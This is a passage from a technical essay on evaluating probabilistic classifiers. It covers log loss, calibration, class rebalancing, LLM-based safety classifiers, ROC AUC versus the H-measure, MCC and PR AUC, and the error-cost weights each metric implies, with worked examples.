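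If this explanation is right, the tree's log loss is just its error rate multiplied by 36.04 and contains no information beyond its accuracy. The multiplier is also arbitrary, because it depends on the clipping threshold. An earlier documentation page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.log_loss* says that versions before 1.2 clipped at 10⁻¹⁵ by default, which would give a log loss of 2.88. Storing the probabilities in single precision would give 1.33 under the current rule.

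Most of the gap in log loss would disappear if the tree gave its chosen class a probability of 0.9167, its actual accuracy, and split the rest equally among the other three classes. Its log loss would then fall to about 0.38, close to the forest's 0.335. The two models differ far less in their ability to separate the classes than the original figures suggest.

The forest avoids the problem by averaging many trees. It can give a class a probability of 0 only if every tree does, and usually at least one tree gives a higher probability. According to the scikit-learn guide, this averaging can even make forests underconfident, so that they rarely give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

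### Overconfidence from training

Naive Bayes tends to push probabilities towards 0 and 1 because it treats related features as independent and so counts the same evidence twice. Gradient boosting is often overconfident too. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026, a different Liu) found that increasing boosting from 10 to 500 rounds raised the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, from 0.061 to 0.125. Adding trees to a random forest lowered it from 0.062 to 0.024.

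Neural networks can become overconfident when they go through the same training data many times. Once a network labels nearly all the training cases correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. That confidence is too high for new cases, where the network makes more errors.

Guo and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2017. They found, as Berta and colleagues recount, that deep networks of the time were more overconfident than earlier ones, and that log loss on new data began to worsen earlier in training than accuracy did. Saving the network when its accuracy peaks can therefore produce a different model from saving it when its log loss is lowest.

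Later research found, however, that large models that see their training data only once are often well calibrated. They tend to become miscalibrated when developers fine-tune them for a specific task over several passes through the data. Miscalibration also remains common in models for tabular data.

Berta and colleagues found that the two parts of log loss reach their lowest points at different times during training, so stopping when total log loss is lowest minimises neither. They recommend measuring log loss after temperature scaling at each stage, keeping the version of the model with the lowest value and then recalibrating it. This reduced the final log loss on image datasets and on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 cases, though the results on smaller datasets were less clear.

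### Inflated scores from rebalanced classes

When positives are rare, developers often train on artificially balanced classes. They may discard negatives (undersampling), repeat positives (oversampling) or use SMOTE, which creates artificial positives between existing ones. The model then learns from a base rate of 50% instead of the population's lower rate, so its scores are too high.

In simple cases, balancing the classes multiplies the predicted odds of a positive by (1 − p) / p, where p is the true base rate. At a base rate of 0.1 the factor is 9, so a case with a true probability of 0.1 gets a predicted probability of 0.5.

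Model C looks like a model trained this way. The odds implied by its three scores are between 6 and 18 times too high. Dividing all three odds by 9, which requires no fitting to the test cases, changes the scores from 0.95, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.679, 0.143 and 0.027. Log loss falls from 0.441 to 0.213, almost as low as the 0.208 from full recalibration.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rebalancing on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. One of their models is a logistic regression that predicts coronary artery disease in 4,407 patients, 11.1% of whom had the disease. The calibration intercept in the table is the shift in log-odds needed to correct the predictions on average, and its ideal value is 0.

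| Training data | ROC AUC | Brier score | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.089 | 0.05 |
| Oversampling | 0.76 | 0.201 | −2.08 |
| Undersampling | 0.75 | 0.212 | −2.12 |
| SMOTE | 0.76 | 0.198 | −2.05 |

Rebalancing left ROC AUC almost unchanged but more than doubled the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Predicting the base rate for every patient would have scored 0.099, so the rebalanced models did much worse than a model that uses no information about individual patients. The intercepts closely match the formula, which gives a shift of −ln(88.9 / 11.1) = −2.08 for 88.9% negatives and 11.1% positives.

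Across all ten datasets, ROC AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, while the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. A results table with only ROC AUC would show almost none of this deterioration.

The effect is less regular in models made of many trees. Liu tested random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets. SMOTE raised the average ECE only from 0.052 to 0.061, while undersampling raised it to 0.186. Dividing the odds by a fixed factor corrected the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial cases change the characteristics of the positives as well as their number. Platt scaling after SMOTE reduced the ECE to 0.021, below that of the original models.

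The worst result was on a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, where undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the size of the training set, only about 50 cases, because another balanced sample of that size did equally badly. But since both samples were balanced, this comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. A model that learned only the artificial base rate, and so predicted 50% for every case, would have an ECE of about 0.49 on this dataset.

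*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, cites 2025 simulations in which recalibration could not always repair models trained on rebalanced classes. It is safer to train on the original classes and lower the threshold if the model finds too few positives. The review also found that none of 71 empirical studies of SMOTE reported any measure of calibration, so their readers could not tell whether the models had this problem.

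### Language models as classifiers

Developers increasingly use large language models as classifiers, for example to decide whether a message breaks a platform's rules. The score is usually the probability the model gives to "flag" rather than "do not flag".

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. These are fairly small open models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones, but the disagreement between the metrics is extreme.

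| Model | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.864 | 1.534 | 0.126 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.827 | 1.506 | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 2.441 | 0.195 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.745 | 1.263 | 0.197 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 1.422 | 0.368 |

The models' best-to-worst rankings on accuracy and log loss have a correlation of −0.66, so more accurate models tend to have worse (higher) log loss. OLMo-2-7B has the best log loss and the second-worst accuracy. All six models have a higher log loss than the 0.693 that a constant score of 0.5 would give, even though five of them label at least two-thirds of the items correctly.

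Hu then fitted a temperature for each model on half the items and tested it on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, so every model was overconfident. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and no predicted label changed. On the items used for fitting, log loss after scaling can't exceed 0.693, because a large enough temperature moves every score to almost exactly 0.5. Most of the log loss in the table therefore comes from the scale of the scores.

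Asking the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 gave better calibration than using the probabilities of their answers. But for all six models, the answer probabilities were better at identifying which items the model had got wrong. So even for a single model, the better source of confidence scores depends on the metric.

Guard models, which specialise in moderation, have similar problems. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that nine of them tended to be overconfident on 12 benchmarks and were badly miscalibrated when users tried to get around the rules. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Safety Reconstructed* that training a guard to predict a one-word verdict encourages overconfidence. Their alternative compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text. It has an ECE of 0.088, compared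 with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard.

Recalibration can make overconfident scores less extreme, but it can't rank cases that share the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before it answers. 99.8% of its scores are practically 0 or 1, much like those of a fully grown decision tree. When at most 1% of harmless content could be flagged, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

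Newer models can show the same disagreement between ranking and probability metrics. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), GPT-6-Luna had a higher ROC AUC than the model Jev on a safety benchmark (0.842 vs. 0.768) but a worse Brier score (0.232 vs. 0.200). Its ECE was 0.230, about three times Jev's 0.076. The 95% intervals overlap for both ROC AUC and the Brier score, so neither lead is certain without a paired test.

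A temperature fitted on one task may not suit another. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models were overconfident on average, especially on difficult tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. A correction that reduces confidence everywhere would worsen calibration on the easy tests.

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) therefore adjusts the correction to each prompt. Classification prompts often include labelled examples, and the model's predictions on these examples show how overconfident it is on that task. A small network trained on results from other models and tasks reduced the ECE of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.2% to 4.5%, without any extra labelled data from the new task.

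### Log loss and the Brier score

A few cases can dominate log loss, which is a common objection to it. If Model D gave three of its missed positives a score of 0 instead of 0.04, the loss on each would be 36.04 with scikit-learn's clipping, up from 3.22. D's log loss would rise from 0.255 to 0.354, worse than the baseline. Its accuracy and MCC would stay the same, and its ROC AUC would fall only from 0.773 to 0.761.

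Whether this severity is reasonable depends on how people will use the probabilities. Someone who relied on a probability of 0 to rule out a disease would want to know about those three patients. But if the test set contains wrong labels, log loss can heavily penalize a model for confident predictions that are actually correct.

The Brier score is the usual alternative to log loss. Like log loss, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. It also splits into a calibration part and a remaining part in the same way, but its penalty for a single case is at most 1. In the example with the three scores of 0, the Brier score stays at 0.071 to three decimals.

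| Model | Log loss | Brier score | Log loss after recalibration | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.387 | 0.080 | 0.284 | 0.075 |
| B | 0.424 | 0.088 | 0.239 | 0.065 |
| C | 0.441 | 0.129 | 0.208 | 0.061 |
| D | 0.255 | 0.071 | 0.255 | 0.071 |
| Baseline | 0.325 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.090 |

Log loss and the Brier score rank the four models identically before and after recalibration. However, the baseline beats A and B on log loss but not on the Brier score. A and B make few errors, but they are almost certain each time they are wrong, and log loss penalizes such errors far more heavily than the Brier score does.

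The limit on the Brier score becomes a weakness when positives are very rare. Suppose that 1% of cases are positive and a model gives every case a score of 0.0001, a hundred times too low. An insurer that set premiums from these scores would collect only about 1% of what it needed to cover claims. The model's log loss is about 65% higher than if it had given every case a score of 0.01 (0.092 instead of 0.056), but its Brier score is only 1% higher (0.0100 instead of 0.0099), a difference that would be lost to rounding in most results tables.

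## Checking whether the ROC curves cross: what ROC AUC shows and what it hides

Choosing better thresholds and recalibrating the scores resolves most of the disagreement between B and C. After both changes, C beats B on accuracy, log loss and ROC AUC. But B still has the higher MCC, 0.522 to 0.516, with each model at its best threshold. Neither change affects how a model orders the cases, so the remaining disagreement must come from differences in how B and C order them. The ROC curves show where those differences arise.

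### Where the curves of B and C cross

Each point below gives the false positive rate, then the true positive rate. B's curve rises from (0, 0) to its only corner at (0.056, 0.60), then runs to (1, 1). C's curve has two corners, at (0.033, 0.50) and (0.222, 0.90). Flagging a random part of a group of tied cases gives a point on the line between two corners.

The ROC curves for B and C cross twice, at false positive rates of about 0.049 and 0.087, and B's is higher only between those two points. At a false positive rate of 0.033, C finds 50% of the positives and B finds 36%. At 0.056, B finds 60% and C finds 54.7%. At 0.222, C is ahead again, with 90% to B's 67%.

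The table gives the true positive rate of all four models at the false positive rates where one of them has a corner.

| False positive rate | A | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.200 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.047 | A |
| 0.013 | 0.209 | 0.144 | 0.200 | 0.280 | D |
| 0.033 | 0.225 | 0.360 | 0.500 | 0.325 | C |
| 0.056 | 0.243 | 0.600 | 0.547 | 0.375 | B |
| 0.222 | 0.376 | 0.671 | 0.900 | 0.708 | C |

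All six pairs of curves cross. C has by far the largest area, but someone who could tolerate almost no false alarms would do better with A.

Some of these crossings could be due to chance. B's lead over C never exceeds about five positives in 100, so it could easily disappear on a new test set. A's lead at the far left depends on A having flagged only two negatives.

### What it means for one curve to dominate another

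One ROC curve dominates another if it is never below the other curve and is above it at one or more points. At any false positive rate, the model with the dominating curve can achieve a true positive rate at least as high as the other model's.

To translate this into costs, let a false alarm cost c and a missed positive 1 − c, so that the cost ratio is (1 − c) / c. With a base rate of p, the average cost per case is

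Cost = c × (1 − p) × FPR + (1 − c) × p × (1 − TPR)

At the same false positive rate, the model with the higher true positive rate makes fewer false negatives and the same number of false positives. A model with a dominating curve, used at its best threshold, therefore never has a higher total weighted error than its rival, however the two kinds of error are weighted.

If both models are calibrated, the same holds for log loss and every other proper scoring rule. A calibrated model's best threshold is c. Flagging a case with score s has an expected cost of (1 − s) × c, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of s × (1 − c), so flagging has the lower expected cost when s is greater than c. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the cost at threshold c over the possible values of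 c, so a model whose expected cost is no higher at any c can't have a worse average.

When two models' ROC curves cross, each model is better for some users. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated models cross the same number of times as their curves of cost against c. After recalibration, the curves for B and C cross twice on each plot, and B has the lower cost when a missed positive costs between two and five times as much as a false alarm. Recalibrating the scores or moving the threshold can't remove this disagreement, because neither lets C reach the corner of B's ROC curve.

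The crossing also explains B's remaining lead on MCC. If C's curve were at or above B's everywhere, C could reach at least 60 true positives with the same 50 false positives, and its MCC would be at least as high as B's.

Dimitriadis and colleagues give a real example of dominance, using four organisations' forecasts of whether a solar flare would occur the next day. The error rate is one minus accuracy.

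| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 0.449 | 0.205 |
| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.172 | 0.515 | 0.263 |
| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.184 | infinite | 0.273 |
| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.193 | 0.587 | 0.275 |

NOAA's forecast has a lower expected loss than ASSA's at every value of c, so it is better for any user, and no proper scoring rule could rank it lower. ASSA and MCSTAT are harder to compare because ASSA has the better Brier score and error rate, but its log loss is infinite and its ROC curve shows the weakest separation of the four.

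Dominance is probably uncommon among close competitors. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that developers usually improve a classifier in small steps and so compare similar models, whose curves are likely to cross. He cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues, who compared several classifiers and found a dominant one on only one of ten datasets.

### Which part of the curve supplies the area

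If one ROC curve dominates another, it also has the larger area, but a model can have a much larger area and still be worse at the false positive rates that matter.

ROC AUC is the average true positive rate across all false positive rates from 0 to 1, weighted equally. More than three-quarters of that range lies to the right of C's second corner, at 0.222. This region accounts for 0.089 of C's 0.107 lead over B, or 83%. A user of C operating there would have to flag more than 290 of the 1,000 cases to find 100 positives, and few clinics or fraud teams could follow up that many.

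One remedy is a partial AUC, which averages the true positive rate over only part of the false positive rate range. For false positive rates up to 0.1, the average true positive rate is 0.464 for C, 0.438 for B, 0.346 for D and 0.236 for A. C's lead over B shrinks from 0.107 on the full AUC to 0.026, while B, which was almost level with D on the full AUC, now leads it by 0.092. The choice of upper limit needs a reason, such as the number of false alarms a team can handle.

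### Hand's objection: each model gets its own cost weights

Hand argues that ROC AUC has a deeper flaw than its treatment of crossing curves. Using it as a measure of misclassification cost means evaluating different models by different standards. The argument is easiest to follow for calibrated models. It extends to other models once they are recalibrated, which doesn't change the AUC as long as the scores stay in the same order.

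We apply the cost formula above with each model using its best threshold, c. Someone who doesn't know c could average the cost over a range of values. One odd way to choose each value is to draw a test case at random and set c to the score the model gave it. We call the resulting average cost L.

1. The false alarm part of the cost is c × (1 − p) × FPR. Because the model is calibrated, a share c of the cases with score c are positive. Multiplying by c and averaging over all cases therefore gives the same result as averaging over the positives alone and multiplying by p. This part of L is p × (1 − p) × the average FPR at the score of a random positive.
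2. That average FPR is the probability that a random negative scores higher than a random positive, which is 1 − AUC.
3. By the same reasoning, the missed positive part is p × (1 − p) × the average of 1 − TPR at the score of a random negative. This average is also 1 − AUC.

Ties can count as half in both parts, because flagging a case whose score equals c costs the same as leaving it alone. Adding the two parts gives

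L = 2p(1 − p) × (1 − AUC)

and therefore

AUC = 1 − L / [2p(1 − p)]

Model D is already calibrated, so its figures can check the result.

| c, the score of the drawn case | Share of cases | Missed positives | False alarms | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 72 | 12 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 30 | 180 | 0.060 |
| 0.04 | 0.75 | 0 | 900 | 0.036 |

The weighted average of the costs is 0.0408. Dividing it by 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 gives 0.227, and subtracting the result from 1 gives D's ROC AUC, 0.773.

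The problem is that the values of c come from the model's own scores. The next table shows them as cost ratios, calculated after recalibrating A, B and C.

| Model | Cost ratios in the average, with their weights |
|---|---|
| A | 11.2 (98%), 0.1 (2%) |
| B | 21.3 (89%), 0.83 (11%) |
| C | 70 (71%), 4.3 (21%), 0.6 (8%) |
| D | 24 (75%), 4 (21%), 0.43 (4%) |

ROC AUC thus measures A almost entirely by the harm from its errors when a missed positive is 11 times as bad as a false alarm, and C mainly by the harm from its errors when a missed positive is 70 times as bad. But how bad it is to miss a tumour depends on the patient and the treatment, not on which model missed it. Hand likens weighting errors differently for each model to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

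### The H-measure and the replies to Hand

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same cost weights for every model. It averages the cost at the best threshold over all values of c from 0 to 1, with weights 6c(1 − c). These weights are highest when the two errors cost the same and fall to 0 at the extremes. Hand rejected equal weights because they would treat very extreme cost ratios as being as likely as moderate ones. The average cost is then compared with that of a model whose scores contain no information:

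H = 1 − average cost of the model / average cost of the uninformative model

H is 1 for perfect separation of the classes and 0 for none. In the worked example it is 0.281 for C, 0.247 for B, 0.194 for D and 0.175 for A. B's H is clearly higher than D's, although D's ROC AUC is higher by 0.001.

Hand reports a similar reversal for two logistic regressions that predict whether bank customers will be good or bad risks. One has a higher H than the other (0.038 against 0.035) but a lower ROC AUC (0.567 against 0.591). Both models are barely better than guessing, and Hand gives no margins of error, so the example shows that the two measures can disagree but not which model is better.

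An invented ROC curve that dips below the diagonal has an area of 0.5, the same as guessing, but its H is 0.348, higher than the 0.293 and 0.288 of two curves with areas of 0.75. The dip doesn't affect H because no user choosing the best threshold would pick one in that part of the curve.

In Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, the main reply is that the incoherence comes from assuming the best threshold for every cost. They drop that assumption. The threshold is still the score of a random case, but c is now drawn separately, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. With costs scaled so that the result is comparable to an error rate, the expected cost becomes

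2p(1 − p) × (1 − AUC) + [p² + (1 − p)²] / 2

The distribution of costs no longer depends on the model, and a higher ROC AUC always means a lower expected cost. But this assumes a strange user, who sets the threshold without regard to what errors cost. At the example's base rate, even a perfect ranking would have an expected cost of 0.41, compared with 0.5 for a random one.

Flach and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new cases, so assuming perfect thresholds is too optimistic. But most users can do better than a random threshold, so Hand's objection still applies when someone will tune the threshold to known costs. It doesn't apply to ROC AUC as a measure of ranking because, as Flach and colleagues note, the probability that a random positive outranks a random negative means the same thing for every model.

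The choice of weights in the H-measure is also partly arbitrary, as Hand concedes, and *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) rejects H's distributional assumptions for that reason. Flach and colleagues show that H is a variation on an older measure, the area under the cost curve, which gives equal weight to every combination of cost and base rate. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposed different default weights for imbalanced data. These peak where c equals the base rate, so errors on the rarer class count more. The four models keep the same order under these weights.

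### Should MCC replace ROC AUC?

Chicco and Jurman (2023) go further than Hand in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, recommending that every scientific field stop using ROC AUC as its standard metric. Some of their arguments are stronger than others.

The square with false positive rates above 0.5 and true positive rates below 0.5 can't affect how ROC AUC ranks models whose curves stay above the diagonal, because it lies entirely under every such curve and adds 0.25 to each area. One complaint about ROC AUC is that it includes regions like this, where the classifier performs badly. In one example, the square makes up 30% of an area of 0.834.

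A better argument is that ROC AUC gives no information about precision, or about the share of unflagged cases that are negative. Chicco and Jurman trained random forests on three sets of medical records, randomly splitting each set 100 times and averaging the results.

| Patients | ROC AUC | MCC at threshold 0.5 | Main weakness at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | 0.781 | 0.135 | precision almost 0 |
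| Chronic kidney disease | 0.875 | 0.128 | low true negative rate |
| Liver cancer | 0.657 | 0.144 | unflagged cases mostly positive |

They conclude that ROC AUC is inflated and that MCC reveals the poor performance. The hepatitis result supports this conclusion, because almost none of the cases the model flagged were positive and the ROC AUC of 0.781 does not show this. That failure would matter a great deal to anyone acting on the model's labels.

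The kidney disease result has another explanation. The low MCC suggests that 0.5 was a bad threshold, much as it is for Model C. A ROC AUC of 0.875 is possible only if the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by at least 0.5 at some threshold, because a curve that always stayed less than 0.5 above the diagonal would have an area below 1 − 0.5² / 2 = 0.875. The model must therefore separate the two classes fairly well at some threshold, and replacing ROC AUC with MCC would have hidden its useful ranking of the cases. Choosing that threshold on the test cases, however, would make the model look better than it is.

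Chicco and Jurman also point out that a high ROC AUC guarantees less than a high MCC, which guarantees four high rates (see "The case for MCC"). They call a ROC AUC high if it exceeds π/4 (about 0.785), the area under a quarter circle. If the whole curve also lies outside that quarter circle, at least one of the true positive and true negative rates is above 0.71 at every threshold, but the other may be very low. In about 70,000 simulated tasks, models with a ROC AUC close to 1 had MCCs from about 0.2 to 1.

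The comparison is a fair warning against treating a high ROC AUC as proof of good predicted labels. It is a less persuasive reason to drop the metric, because ROC AUC describes a ranking before anyone has chosen a threshold. Chicco and Jurman acknowledge that MCC depends on the base rate and on a conventional threshold, usually 0.5, and they recommend it for studies in which positives and negatives are equally important, which excludes many medical uses.

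The simulations in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* support keeping ROC AUC. Across the 156 resampled versions of the reoffending data, the variance of a trained model's rank was 0.11 to 0.42 under ROC AUC, 0.53 to 0.93 under accuracy, and 0.59 to 1.25 under MCC. The paper describes MCC as the second most consistent metric for most models, but in its results, rank varied less under accuracy than under MCC for four of the five trained models.

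Part of ROC AUC's advantage comes from using every threshold, while the other metrics used only 0.5. When the study averaged the other metrics over more thresholds, most of them also became more stable. The evidence comes from a single dataset, and stability isn't always desirable. In the worked example, ROC AUC ranks C first at any base rate, so it doesn't show that the best model by accuracy and MCC changes from A to C as positives become more common.

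Van Calster and colleagues treat ROC AUC as a measure of discrimination only, meaning how well the scores separate positives from negatives. On this view, ROC AUC and MCC measure different things, so a low MCC beside a high ROC AUC is a reason to check the threshold and the base rate before rejecting the model.

### Precision–recall curves and rare positives

Many researchers prefer the area under the precision–recall curve, PR AUC, when positives are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, describes ROC AUC as potentially misleading under severe imbalance and PR AUC as more informative, citing a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024). They used a language model to help review more than 1.5 million papers and found that authors often made the claim without a citation or cited papers that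 don't argue it.

The two areas are more alike than their curves suggest. If there are no ties, both can be computed by going through the positives and counting the negatives that score higher than each one:

ROC AUC = 1 − average of (negatives ranked higher / all negatives)

PR AUC = 1 − average of (negatives ranked higher / all cases flagged at that point)

The cases flagged at that point are the positive itself and everything ranked above it. There are few of them near the top of the ranking, so a single misplaced negative there lowers PR AUC a lot. ROC AUC, by contrast, divides by the same number at every point in the ranking.

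Suppose a model ranks ten cases, two of them positive, and puts the positives second and fifth. Swapping either positive with the negative just above it corrects the order of one positive-negative pair.

| Ranks of the two positives | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 (original) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 1 and 5 (top mistake corrected) | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 4 (lower mistake corrected) | 0.81 | 0.50 |

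The two corrected models have the same ROC AUC, but the first has a much higher PR AUC. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, correcting any such mistake raises ROC AUC by the same amount but raises PR AUC more when the mistake is higher in the ranking.

They conclude that the choice between ROC AUC and PR AUC should depend on which mistakes matter, regardless of class balance. PR AUC suits someone who will act only on the highest scores and needs to avoid false alarms. If missed positives are the greater danger, mistakes among the lower scores deserve more weight than PR AUC gives them.

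Rarity still matters in practice. A dataset might have one positive and 100,000 negatives. If a new model reduces the number of negatives ranked above the positive from 100 to 10, an investigator working down the list finds it on the 11th case instead of the 101st. ROC AUC rises only from 0.9990 to 0.9999, while PR AUC rises from 0.010 to 0.091. In a table rounded to two decimals, only PR AUC would show the improvement.

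A disagreement between ROC AUC and PR AUC doesn't by itself show which ranking is right. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) tested methods for predicting missing connections in networks and found that the two metrics ranked them quite differently when negatives outnumbered positives by ten to one. It recommends PR AUC, partly because ROC AUC is unaffected by imbalance. That is a reason to prefer PR AUC only if the test set has a realistic base rate and errors among the top-ranked predictions matter most.

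In the worked example, PR AUC, computed by averaging precision over the positives found at each step, is 0.447 for C, 0.367 for B, 0.344 for D and 0.262 for A. H and the partial AUC rank the models in the same order. All three metrics give more weight than ROC AUC does to the part of the curve where B beats D.

PR AUC is harder to compare across datasets because a random ranking scores about the base rate. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, give an example from the image dataset CIFAR-10. A common test treats one of its ten classes as normal and the other nine as anomalies, so 90% of the cases are positive and a PR AUC of 0.90 may be no better than chance. On a time-series benchmark with 0.19% anomalies, the same value would be excellent. Hermary and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on which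 metric to use for such data.

McDermott and colleagues also warn that choosing models by PR AUC can be unfair to groups with low base rates. When one group has a much higher base rate than another, its members tend to get the highest scores, so improving their ranking raises PR AUC the most. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by PR AUC favoured the 5% group, and in one version the ranking of the 1% group became worse. Choosing by ROC AUC improved both about equally. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups' base rates were similar, and showed the predicted bias more clearly where the rates differed more.

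## The error costs each metric assumes

When two ROC curves cross, the better model depends on how serious a missed positive is compared with a false alarm. Accuracy, MCC and log loss each imply a relative weight for these two errors, though people who report the metrics rarely state it. Writing each metric as a penalty on errors makes its weighting explicit and shows which model suits which user.

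### Expected cost and the best threshold

As in the previous section, a false alarm costs c and a missed positive costs 1 − c. Written with counts instead of rates, the average cost per case is

Expected cost = [c × FP + (1 − c) × FN] / n

Only the cost ratio, r = (1 − c) / c, affects which model has the lowest total cost. That total is easier to calculate by hand in units of one false alarm, as FP + r × FN.

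The formula assigns no cost to correct decisions, although treating a sick patient also costs money. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) shows that this doesn't change how models rank, provided each error's cost is measured relative to the correct decision. The cost of a miss is then the cost of missing a positive minus the cost of catching it, and the cost of a false alarm is the cost of flagging a negative minus the cost of leaving it alone. The remaining cost is the same for every model on the test set.

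As the previous section showed, the best threshold for a calibrated model is c, or 1 / (1 + r) in terms of the cost ratio. This is 0.5 if both errors are equally bad, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Doctors can use the same relation in reverse, to find their cost ratio from a threshold they consider reasonable. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is advanced surgery at a probability of 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% possible. These correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5, so experts can differ more than tenfold on the same decision.

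### Accuracy, the Brier score and log loss as costs

When c = 1/2, the cost ratio is 1 and the expected cost is (FP + FN) / (2n), or half the error rate. Accuracy is therefore 1 minus twice this expected cost. It gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, even in prostate cancer screening, where, as Flores and colleagues point out, a miss can lead to death and a false alarm to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction.

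Accuracy assumes that false positives and false negatives have equal costs, even when the threshold is lowered. Someone who flags cases at 0.1 and then reports accuracy has chosen the labels as if a false negative were nine times as bad as a false positive, but scored them as if the two were equally bad. This is one reason Van Calster and colleagues call accuracy improper at most clinically relevant thresholds, meaning that a model with the correct probabilities can score lower than one with wrong probabilities.

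The Brier score and log loss average over many cost ratios. To see how, imagine users with every possible value of c, each of whom takes the model's scores at face value and flags cases that score at least c. Users whose c is above s miss a positive with score s, and each pays 1 − c. Users whose c is at most s flag a negative with score s, and each pays c. If users with cost c have weight w(c), the weighted totals are

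Positive with score s: ∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) × w(c) dc

Negative with score s: ∫₀ˢ c × w(c) dc

Equal weights, w(c) = 1, give (1 − s)² / 2 for the positive and s² / 2 for the negative. These are half the squared differences that make up the Brier score, so **the Brier score is twice the plain average of expected cost over all c.**

With w(c) = 1 / [c(1 − c)], the positive's contribution simplifies to ∫ₛ¹ dc / c = −ln s and the negative's to ∫₀ˢ dc / (1 − c) = −ln(1 − s), which is log loss. Neither derivation requires the model to be calibrated.

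Flores and colleagues trace these results to a 1966 paper. Their Theorem 2.4 states the Brier result without the factor of 2, although the proof in their appendix produces it. Model D confirms the factor, since its Brier score of 0.0708 is twice its average cost over all c, 0.0354. The omission can't change a ranking, but it would mislead anyone who reads a Brier score as an average cost.

The two metrics differ greatly in how much they care about extreme cost ratios.

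| Cost ratio | Range of c | Weight in the plain average | Weight in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.091 to 0.5 | 0.409 | 2.303 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.0099 to 0.091 | 0.081 | 2.303 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.0010 to 0.0099 | 0.009 | 2.303 |

Log loss gives every tenfold range of cost ratios the same weight, however extreme, whereas the Brier score puts half its weight on ratios between 1/3 and 3. Log loss's equal weighting explains why it penalizes a positive with a score near 0 so severely. Such a score causes a miss even for users who would tolerate thousands of false alarms to avoid one, and log loss includes the cost to all of these users.

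It also explains much of Model D's original win on log loss, since about 80% of D's lead over B comes from cost ratios above 10 or below 1/10. Someone who is certain that their ratio is between those limits should be cautious about choosing D because of that lead.

ROC AUC, by contrast, takes its values of c from each model's own scores, which is Hand's objection to it.

### MCC has no fixed cost ratio

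In accuracy, one more caught positive always offsets one false alarm. In balanced accuracy, it offsets as many false alarms as there are negatives per positive, which is 9 in the worked example. In MCC, the number of false alarms it offsets depends on the confusion matrix.

To find it, differentiate MCC with respect to true positives and false positives, and divide the gain from one by the loss from the other. Let P and N be the numbers of positives and negatives, F the number of flagged cases, and S = n × TP − P × F the numerator of MCC. Then

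Exchange rate = (N / S − g) / (P / S + g), where g = (n − 2F) / [2F(n − F)]

For Model B, S is 49,000 and g is 0.00398, so the rate is (0.01837 − 0.00398) / (0.00204 + 0.00398) = 2.4.

| Model | Cases flagged | False alarms that one more caught positive is worth, by MCC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 1.0 |
| D | 40 | 1.6 |
| B | 110 | 2.4 |
| C | 290 | 5.2 |

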